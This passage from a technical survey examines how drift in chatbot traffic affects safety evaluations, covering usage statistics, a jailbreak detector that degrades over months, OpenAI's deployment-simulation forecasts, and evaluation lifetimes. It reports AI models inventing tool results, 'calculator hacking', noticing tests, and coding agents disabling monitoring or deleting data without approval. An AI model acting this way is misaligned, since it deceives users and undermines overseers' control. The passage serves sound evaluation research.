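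Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts, chosen for their contrast. The later prompts tended to be longer and more often gave detailed formatting instructions. Some of this drift may come from a few heavy users. In the samples they read, high-volume users often sent variations on one template, which remain in the data after exact duplicates are removed.

### What older training data cost

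The second half of the study tested whether models trained on older prompts give worse answers to newer ones. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned each of three small open models on 27 different sets of WildChat prompts and answers, producing 81 models. For each of the 64 time gaps, they compared a model trained on prompts up to the earlier date with one trained on prompts up to and including the test month. Both answered the same 100 prompts from that month, and GPT-4o chose the better answer.

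The models with older training data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied 16%. Excluding ties, they lost 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. The loss rate tended to rise with the time gap.

This small disadvantage probably understates the value of recent data, because the compared models' training sets overlapped. In one of the study's examples, the older model was trained on months 0 to 2 and the newer model on months 0 to 5. About half of the newer model's prompts therefore came from the same three months as the older model's, and only about a sixth came from the test month.

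The paper's abstract reports a much larger figure, an average loss rate of 73%. That average also includes models tested on a different group of users or a different place from the one they were trained on. Those models lost 87% and 88% of their comparisons and won only 1% to 2%, so the 73% figure considerably overstates the effect of time.

The similarity scores do not explain this difference. Prompts from different user groups had an average MAUVE score of 0.61, so they were more alike than prompts from different times, yet the models lost twice as often. Prompts from Tokyo and California scored 0.54, the same as the average for prompts from different times, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. This may be partly because the training sets for different groups and places did not overlap. An evaluator can't predict how much performance will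 suffer from a MAUVE score alone.

The study also measured the quality of answers rather than their safety. GPT-4o judged them on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Each comparison was between two systems on the same prompts, whereas estimating R(W′) − R(W) requires testing one fixed system on both earlier and later traffic. A model can lose a comparison with another model even if its own failure rate hasn't changed.

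### Usage statistics from 2024 to 2026

Company statistics cover far more people than WildChat and are more recent, but they sort messages into broad topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI has since published a longer monthly series, Signals. The *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 for individual plans, excluding enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex.

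Anthropic (2026) compared Claude usage in November 2025 and February 2026 in its March *Economic Index* report. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) added daily and hourly patterns.

The first five rows of the table come from Chatterji and colleagues. The next two are Signals figures reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The coursework row and the first row on Claude's personal use come from Anthropic's March report, and the last row from Anthropic's June report.

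| Kind of use | Period | Earlier share | Later share | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing | One year from July 2024 | 36% | 24% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT, seeking information | One year from July 2024 | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT, technical help | One year from July 2024 | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT, images and other media | One year from July 2024 | 2% | 7% | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT, not for work | June 2024 to June 2025 | 53% | 73% | 1.4 |
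| ChatGPT, writing (Signals) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 34.1% | 21.4% | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT, seeking information (Signals) | July 2024 to September 2026 | 16.7% | 20.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude, coursework | November 2025 to February 2026 | 19% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Claude, personal use | November 2025 to February 2026 | 35% | 42% | 1.2 |
| Claude, personal use | Weekdays to weekends, spring 2026 | about 35% | just under 50% | 1.4 |

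These figures give minimum values for the quantities in the earlier bounds. The combined share of writing and technical help in ChatGPT's traffic fell by 19 percentage points in a year, so the total variation distance over that year was at least 0.19. Images and other media became 3.5 times as common, so the largest density ratio was at least 3.5. If the ratio was exactly 3.5, a measured rate of 10.95 failures per 100,000 guarantees only that the later rate is at most about 38 per 100,000.

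Finer categories never lower these minimums and often raise them. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work use of ChatGPT in a year. Among businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface (API), Anthropic found that the shares of automated sales outreach and automated financial trading each at least doubled in three months. However, almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, so entirely new kinds of use seem rare by this classification. But it sorts conversations by occupational task and would not separate a harmless request from a dangerous one within the same task.

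Large changes also happen within days. The share of personal conversations with Claude rises by almost 15 percentage points between weekdays and weekends, about twice as much as it rose over the three winter months. Anthropic found that questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer who used monthly averages to limit density ratios to 2 would have set the limit too low for that day.

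Short samples can make seasonal change look like a trend. The February figures for Claude come from a single week, when students in some countries were on winter break, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to the break. It also mentions an increase in new users, who tend to use Claude more casually.

### Measurement error in the statistics

How researchers draw a sample can affect their results as much as the drift they want to measure. The Signals data and the study by Chatterji and colleagues cover ChatGPT over nearly the same year and use the same classifier instructions. Information seeking rose by 10 percentage points in the study but, as Search Engine Journal points out, by only 1.6 points in Signals, from 16.7% to 18.3%. The two agree better on writing, which fell by 12 points in the study and 8.4 points in Signals.

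The study took one message from each sampled conversation, while Signals samples messages directly. Long conversations may therefore have more weight in Signals, which could explain some of the gap. An evaluator who compared a 2024 figure from one series with a 2025 figure from the other would mistake part of the gap for drift.

Both sources found that work use declined. Chatterji and colleagues found a fall from 47% to 27% of messages in a year, and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fall from 51.6% to 32.2% in Signals.

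Users can also move from one product to another. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined in ChatGPT because programmers moved to coding tools that reach the models through the API. At Anthropic, computing tasks likewise became less common on Claude's website and more common in the API. The developer's models still answer programming questions outside the chat product, often with different safeguards and more freedom to act, but someone who monitors only the chat product would see just the decline.

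Evidence on ChatGPT suggests that existing users also change how they use it, so an evaluator probably can't account for drift just by reweighting an old result by when people signed up. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the decline in the share of work messages mainly to changes within each group of users who joined at the same time. OpenAI found that, six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

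The mix of broad topics in a very large service nevertheless seems to change slowly from month to month. Between August and September 2026, writing went from 20.6% to 21.4% of ChatGPT messages and information seeking from 20.7% to 20.2%. The mix in WildChat is far less steady. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing often made up between a third and a half of its monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, and 53.7% in November 2023. A small sample from one country fluctuates more by chance, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the LENS score of 0.54 as typical of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

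None of these statistics gives the share of sensitive conversations, which the running example depends on. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) comes closest, having followed individual participants over time and found that they increasingly brought up sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. In a service where ordinary conversations rarely fail, this kind of growth could raise the failure rate even if the shares of writing, information seeking and the other broad topics stayed the same. Checking this directly would require failure rates over time, such as the weekly rates OpenAI has measured for ChatGPT.

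### A jailbreak detector that stayed the same

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tracked a fixed jailbreak detector as traffic changed. The detector was a small language model that reads each prompt and flags jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. They assembled 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month and did not update it after that.

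Over the next nine months, the share of attacks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector did not change, and the study assumes that a prompt's correct label never changes, so the rise must come from drift in the prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the number of attacks that get past the detector rises from 0.2 to 5.5 per 100,000 conversations.

The size of the increase depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The 5.5% miss rate applies when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. If it may flag 1%, it misses only 2.5% of attacks in the final month. But in a service with a billion harmless prompts a day, that would raise daily false alarms from one million to ten million.

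Retraining largely solved the problem on this data. Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels, without human help after the first month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, matching the result with human labels. They credit the slow pace of change, since a detector can label next week's attacks correctly only if they resemble those it was trained on.

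The method fails when that condition doesn't hold. With only one week of human labels at the start and monthly retraining, the detector did no better than one that was never retrained. Piet and colleagues also tried two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% in one family and 14% in the other. A detector can therefore keep up with familiar attacks for months and still miss most attacks of a new kind.

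These percentages are an uncertain measure of how quickly real attacks change, because most of the attack data is simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks come from 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from these, half according to total votes and half according to how fast the votes were growing, and paired each with a different harmful request. The remaining 900 came from forums and similar sites.

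The attacks are therefore far from independent. A 28-day window contains roughly 365 of them, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 20 missed attacks. One popular original that the detector didn't recognise could account for all 20. The rise in misses probably reflects real change in the attacks people shared, but its size depends heavily on a few originals and on how votes translate into use.

WildChat's prompts and these attacks are also single messages to chatbots, dating from 2023 and the first half of 2024. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 people were increasingly using Claude for long tasks in which the model works by itself. Neither dataset can show how that kind of traffic changes over time.

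### How deployment itself causes drift

New releases change a system's traffic, even when every user is well-meaning. After OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image tools in spring 2025, the share of messages about images and other media spiked, then settled above its earlier level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that this share rose to 7.8% after another image release in April 2026. A developer can anticipate such drift because it chooses the release date and knows what the new feature does, so it can test image requests before releasing an image tool.

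Attackers respond to what the system refuses. Piet and colleagues describe a cycle in which users discover a jailbreak and share it, others adopt it, developers train their models to resist it, and attackers look for a new one. The distribution of attacks at any time therefore depends on f, the system's failure rate on each prompt. Ordinary users may move towards or away from prompts on which the system fails, but attackers deliberately search for those prompts because they want it to fail.

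Changes in a system's behaviour can cause drift in its traffic, because attackers may switch methods when one is blocked. The two therefore can't be treated as separate. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are attacks. Ninety use method A, which works half the time, and ten use method B, which works a fifth of the time. That gives 45 + 2 = 47 failures. The developer then blocks method A completely. If it replays the old traffic through the improved system, it finds only the 2 failures from method B. But if everyone who used A switches to B, the new traffic produces 100 × 0.2 = 20 failures.

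The improvement is real, since failures fell from 47 to 20, but the old traffic predicted only 2, a tenth of the actual number. The two windows differ in only 90 of every 100,000 conversations, a total variation distance of 0.0009, so statistics on broad topics would not reveal the change. The density ratio for method B is 10, which bounds failures at 10 times the predicted 2, equal to the 20 that occurred. To use that bound in advance, the developer would have had to guess how many attackers would switch methods. If attackers had invented a third method instead, no ratio would have given a bound, and the same is true of any new kind of conversation.

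Attackers can keep searching for weaknesses in the same model and sharing what they find, so the failure rate can rise even if the developer changes nothing. The detector study leaves out part of this effect. Its attackers were reacting to the chatbots of 2023, and Piet and colleagues assume that none of them knew about the detector or tried to get around it. In a real deployment, people whose prompts the detector blocked would notice and try something else, so the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% may well understate how fast a fixed safeguard becomes less effective.

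## Forecasting a new model's failure rates from earlier conversations

OpenAI replays earlier conversations through a new model to predict how often the model will fail after release, a method it calls deployment simulation. This is the most direct public test of whether a result from one period of traffic holds in a later one, because OpenAI later measured the rates it had forecast. In the example of attackers who switch methods, a replay predicted only a tenth of the failures that followed. Williams and colleagues measured the size of the errors in ChatGPT's actual traffic.

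### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. Keep everything that came before each message in its conversation and discard everything after it. The result is the opening of a conversation.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, and add any to the list.
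4. Have a judge model grade the replies for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. Freeze the grading instructions and record the failure rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

For GPT-5.4, the comparison covered days 7 to 21 after release.

The new model has a chance f(x) of failing on opening x. The forecast is the average of f(x) over openings from the earlier window W, and it predicts the average over openings from the later window W′. A change in traffic between the windows causes error, but a change in behaviour between the two models doesn't, because the simulation measures the new model's behaviour directly.

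The persistence forecast predicts that the next window's failure rate will equal the last one's. It is right only if the traffic and the model's behaviour both stay the same, or if their changes cancel out by chance, so simulation should beat it easily.

The openings depend on the old model as well as the users, because a long conversation contains the old model's earlier replies. If the new model is blunter, later openings will contain its blunter replies and users' different reactions to them. The simulation misses this change because it produces only one reply per opening. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully.

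The new model could also detect that a conversation is a replay and behave differently. GPT-5.2 showed little sign of this. When asked, it classed 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones.

### The traffic behind the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

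The traffic came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history), employee and enterprise accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and all conversations with file attachments. They caution that their rates best describe this filtered traffic. The filter could matter for safety if people prefer Temporary Chats for subjects they do not want on record.

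The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11 to January 31, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes from March 12 to 26. The midpoints of the two periods are about ten weeks apart, and only the first period includes the winter holidays.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies. The persistence forecast is the rate measured for GPT-5.2.

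| Kind of failure | Simulation forecast | Persistence forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
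| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would become about three times as common. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

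OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some failures remain a hundred times as common as others. The published GPT-5.4 figures alone give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the persistence forecast.

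#### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about exact rates than about which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues checked whether the simulated and actual rates moved in the same direction from the old model to the new one. They compared this method with OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts, which consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly. The benchmark covers only nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

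In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the benchmark of challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the benchmark's six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any of its prompts, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the benchmark in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the benchmark in 16. The simulation was probably better, but the gap between 92% and 54% is based on few cases and is partly due to extremism prompts that had become too easy.

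#### Comparison with the persistence forecast

The main hypothesis of the study was that simulation would forecast rates more accurately than persistence. The results for GPT-5.4 do not support it.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. If the forecast is q and the actual rate is p, the score per reply is

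−[p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A sign-flip test recalculated the average difference for every possible combination of signs on the 20 category differences, as if the two methods were interchangeable. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed differences did (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation is better.

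This result depends heavily on one category, invented facts. Without it, the simulation's average score would have been better than that of persistence. The score gives most weight to common failures, so underestimating invented facts 2.5-fold hurt the simulation more, relative to persistence, than underestimating calculator hacking 21-fold. The measured rates of invented facts are also in doubt. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category, possibly more for one model than another.

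Measuring the error as a ratio, which Williams and colleagues consider closer to what developers care about, also does not clearly show which method is better. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation came within a factor of two in 15 categories and persistence in 13, but the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for persistence.

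The paper points out that the simulation did better on large changes, which it considers the most important. The simulation had a smaller error than the persistence forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. However, splitting the categories this way favours the simulation. The persistence forecast's error is exactly the change in the rate, so the categories that changed most are also the ones where it did worst. A developer does not know before release which categories will change most.

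The earlier releases suggest that the simulation's advantage over persistence varies. The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine kinds of harmful content. The published rates show that the simulation came closer than persistence for eight of them when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for only three when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, and for seven when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. Persistence can also never predict a change, a practical weakness that no score reflects.

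### The preregistration and its corrections

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing whichever method fits the results, but in this case the forecasts changed twice.

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these forecasts were blind, but they were made after deployment. OpenAI's summary describes them only as preregistered.

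After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had made the challenging-prompts forecasts look worse than they should. The researchers had also miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for invented facts, registering it as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made persistence look inaccurate, since the actual GPT-5.4 rate was 322.3.

The table shows how the simulation did at each stage. Williams and colleagues report all three, which makes the effect of each change visible.

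| Version | Better than persistence | p | Better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat persistence in any version. Its advantage over challenging prompts is more consistent, but it was not significant in the forecasts made before the release. The team does not count the final figure of 0.047 as confirmation because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The challenging-prompts forecasts were also a weak baseline, because the team fitted a line with two free parameters to only three earlier models for each category. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000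 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4.

### How much of the error came from drift

A forecast can miss because the traffic changed or because the simulation did not match the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own traffic after release. That gives three rates for each kind of failure:

- A is the simulated rate of GPT-5.4 on openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast.
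- B is the simulated rate of GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic.
- C is the actual rate of GPT-5.4.

A and B use the same model, simulator and graders, so any difference between them comes from the openings. B and C use the same traffic, so any difference comes from the simulator. The two errors multiply to give the full one:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

Errors from drift and from the simulator can also cancel out. If drift halves the forecast and a flaw in the simulator doubles it, the forecast will be right by accident.

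The largest errors came more from the simulator than from drift. With a perfect simulator, the error in each of the 20 categories would have been at most a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

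The factor of 2.5 is the closest public evidence to a direct measurement of how drift affects failure rates, because the traffic changed while the model and graders stayed the same. Some of the difference may be chance. If a failure occurs 5 times in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 contains about ten cases, and two such samples of identical traffic would differ by a factor of 2.4 or more about one time in twenty. Some of the difference also comes from the old model's replies in the openings rather than from changes in what users want.

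However, the factor of 2.5 comes from one product, one change of model and a gap of about ten weeks, so drift could be larger in other cases. In the running example, doubling the sensitive share raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.9, so a modest change in a small part of the traffic can easily raise it by a factor of 2.5.

Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic. If later traffic is different, the forecast applies to conversations that no longer take place. They note that the sampled traffic can change because users behave differently or because privacy updates alter what OpenAI can sample. They also warn against taking the results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

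### Which weeks to replay

An operator forecasting the next window has to choose how far back to sample. A long sampling period covers more seasons and contains more failures, but a short recent one is probably more similar to the window being forecast. The bound for slowly drifting rates has the same trade-off.

Williams and colleagues chose long sampling windows but later doubted that choice, because failure rates in the median category had varied more within one model's time in service than between models. Taken at face value, this means that using openings from old conversations can add as much error as ignoring the new model. They conclude that sampling only the most recent traffic may reduce the error from drift. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study end about five weeks before GPT-5.4's release, so more recent conversations might have improved the forecasts.

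The pattern reverses above the 75th percentile. In the categories with the most variation, changing the model mattered more than the passage of time. Forecasts are also most useful in these categories.

Drift may not explain all of this variation. Besides the system prompt updates already mentioned, chance probably contributed. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, each week would have about 14,000. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear once or twice a week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero without any change in the traffic.

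A better test would replay openings from different weeks through one fixed model and grade all the results the same way. The comparison of A and B does this for two windows. Extending it to every week of a deployment would separate drift from changes to the system prompt, and larger weekly samples would reduce the noise.

### Replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Williams and colleagues tested whether outside evaluators, who have no access to ChatGPT's logs, could use older public conversations instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared using WildChat, the forecast of which would have the lower failure rate was correct 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

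This loss is smaller than the age of the prompts would suggest. The LENS study found that WildChat prompts changed considerably within a single year, and by the time of these forecasts the prompts were about two to three years old. They also came from a different group of people, who used much weaker models. But prompts can change a great deal without affecting the failure rate, as in the earlier example of spreadsheet questions replacing recipe questions.

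Individual forecasts can be much further off than the average, though. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the replay to five models and 19 kinds of failure. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For an actual rate of 11 per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 120 per 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, over rates that spanned four orders of magnitude.

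The forecast errors were concentrated in newer kinds of use. They were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, as in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to WildChat, where about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting. Still, replaying WildChat through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations did not have this fault. An old prompt can therefore expose a new fault if the situation that triggers it already existed.

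External evaluators also lack access to the tested model's private reasoning, which the study's judge models could read but OpenAI does not publish. Without it, the average error on WildChat for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Rare failures and new ones

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4's traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 3 per 100,000. This threshold follows from the sample size of 700,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times in that sample, and the chance that it occurs fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such misbehaviours, the chance that at least one of them occurs fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The audit found no new kind of misalignment.

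The calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times, but there is little evidence for this. The team applied its audit retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before release. That test shows the audit catching only one fault, which was fairly common.

The same reasoning gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000 for the audit after release, which had the largest sample, with 200,000 simulated conversations. For failures that the graders already look for, OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

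Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the kinds of conversation where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as Bishop and Povyakalo proposed for rare reactor emergencies. This would reduce the number of conversations needed to measure known dangers. It would not help with failures that only arise when a new capability changes what people ask for, so Williams and colleagues recommend continuing other tests aimed at rare and severe risks.

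### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept using the method, but the published forecasts are difficult to compare. In April 2026, it used GPT-5.4 traffic to forecast that graders would mark about 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 as harassment. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that errors could come from drift in the traffic, drift in its own measurement software, and imperfect simulation. It later could not check the April forecasts fairly.

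The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. Most of that gap must come from the measurement or the traffic rather than the model, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models on GPT-5.5 traffic with the same software. The only significant differences in that simulation were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health.

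The simulator seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That figure isn't comparable to the study's 1.5, because only the latter includes error from drift. If the mismatch between simulation and product continues to shrink, drift will make up a growing share of the remaining error.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra applied the method to coding agents, which can take hundreds of actions in a single task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues had shown that such simulations can look realistic, using about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI employees. When the simulating model had a copy of the code, the original conversation and records of earlier tool responses, a judge model mistook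 the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal tasks. It flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Drift can't explain the difference because both models had the same tasks, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But drift could still make Astra's rate of misbehaviour after release differ from its rate in this test, and OpenAI warns that employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

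The simulation was also less realistic for Astra, the newer model. The judge picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the comparison between the two models remains valid. Astra's absolute rate of serious flags is less certain, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

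## How long an evaluation stays informative

Every measured failure rate and every forecast goes out of date as the traffic and the system change. An operator who knows roughly how fast a system's reliability changes can calculate how long a result stays useful. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, set out this calculation and apply it to an AI agent that interviews job candidates.

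### Uncertainty that grows each week

The model treats reliability as a hidden quantity θ, which an evaluation can only estimate. The error of that estimate has variance P, so its standard error is √P. Each week θ moves by an unpredictable amount that averages zero and has variance q. (Planned repairs enter the model separately, since the operator knows when they happen.)

If the weekly moves are independent, their variances add up. As an estimate of the system's current reliability, a result that is h weeks old therefore has variance P + qh. Let D be the smallest change in θ that would matter to the operator. The result reaches the end of its useful life when the standard deviation of the uncertainty equals D:

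P + qh = D², so h = (D² − P)/q

Suppose the operator measures reliability on a quality scale where q = 0.04, P = 0.05 and D = 0.5. The horizon is then (0.25 − 0.05)/0.04 = 5 weeks. A larger sample reduces P but not q, so even a perfect measurement (P = 0) would stay informative for only 6.25 weeks. If P were above 0.25, the test would be too imprecise to be useful even on the day it was run.

This definition of useful is lenient. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, reliability at the horizon has a 32% chance of being more than D away from the estimate. An operator who will accept only a 5% chance must replace D with D/1.96 in the formula, which cuts the five weeks to less than three days. A safety claim would presumably need a limit closer to 5%.

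### When to test again

How often to test also depends on cost. Let c be the cost of one evaluation, and κ the weekly cost of acting on an uncertain estimate, per unit of variance. Testing every h weeks costs c/h per week. Between tests the variance rises from P to P + qh, so on average it is P + qh/2. The total weekly cost is

c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/h² + κq/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

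h = √(2c/(κq))

If an evaluation costs $1,000, κ is $12,500 and q is 0.04, the operator should test every two weeks. Quadrupling q would halve the interval.

The formula treats P as fixed, but testing more often also makes each estimate more precise, because earlier results are still somewhat informative. The formula works well only when a batch's sampling variance is small compared with the drift between tests. With a sampling variance of 0.08, Zhang and Esposito's full formula gives about 1.7 weeks instead of two in this example.

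κ is the hardest number to find. It depends on the volume of traffic, the loss from each failure and how sharply failures increase as reliability falls. For a catastrophic failure, nobody can reliably estimate any of these. Zhang and Esposito did not know c or κ for the agent they studied, so they calculated only the horizon. They also prove that an evaluation, however often the operator repeats it, has no value if its result cannot change what the operator repairs.

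### A five-week horizon for a voice agent

The agent conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 live video interviews a week for micro1, a recruitment company. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, interruptions and whether sound and picture matched. The main index averages the nine scores and is measured in standard deviations between recordings.

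After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the index rose by 0.53 over the period. The weekly movement that the company's change log did not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q was about 0.0074. For D they used 0.20, the change around the April 12 release, which was the largest around any release in the study. Their forecasts imply that P was about 0.003 at the last batch, which gives

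(0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074 = 5 weeks

The 95% interval for the horizon runs from 1 to 21 weeks. It is this wide because fourteen batches are too few to estimate a variance well, so the weekly standard deviation could be anywhere between 0.041 and 0.180. The horizon depends on the square of the standard deviation, which turns a fourfold range into a roughly twentyfold one.

The index also moved in a few sudden steps, which a random walk describes badly. The largest was a jump of 0.34 in late May, with no logged release near it. When Zhang and Esposito allowed a jump of any size at that point as well as at the releases, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. A value of zero implies an infinite horizon, but the upper end of the new interval for weekly movement still implies a horizon of less than two weeks.

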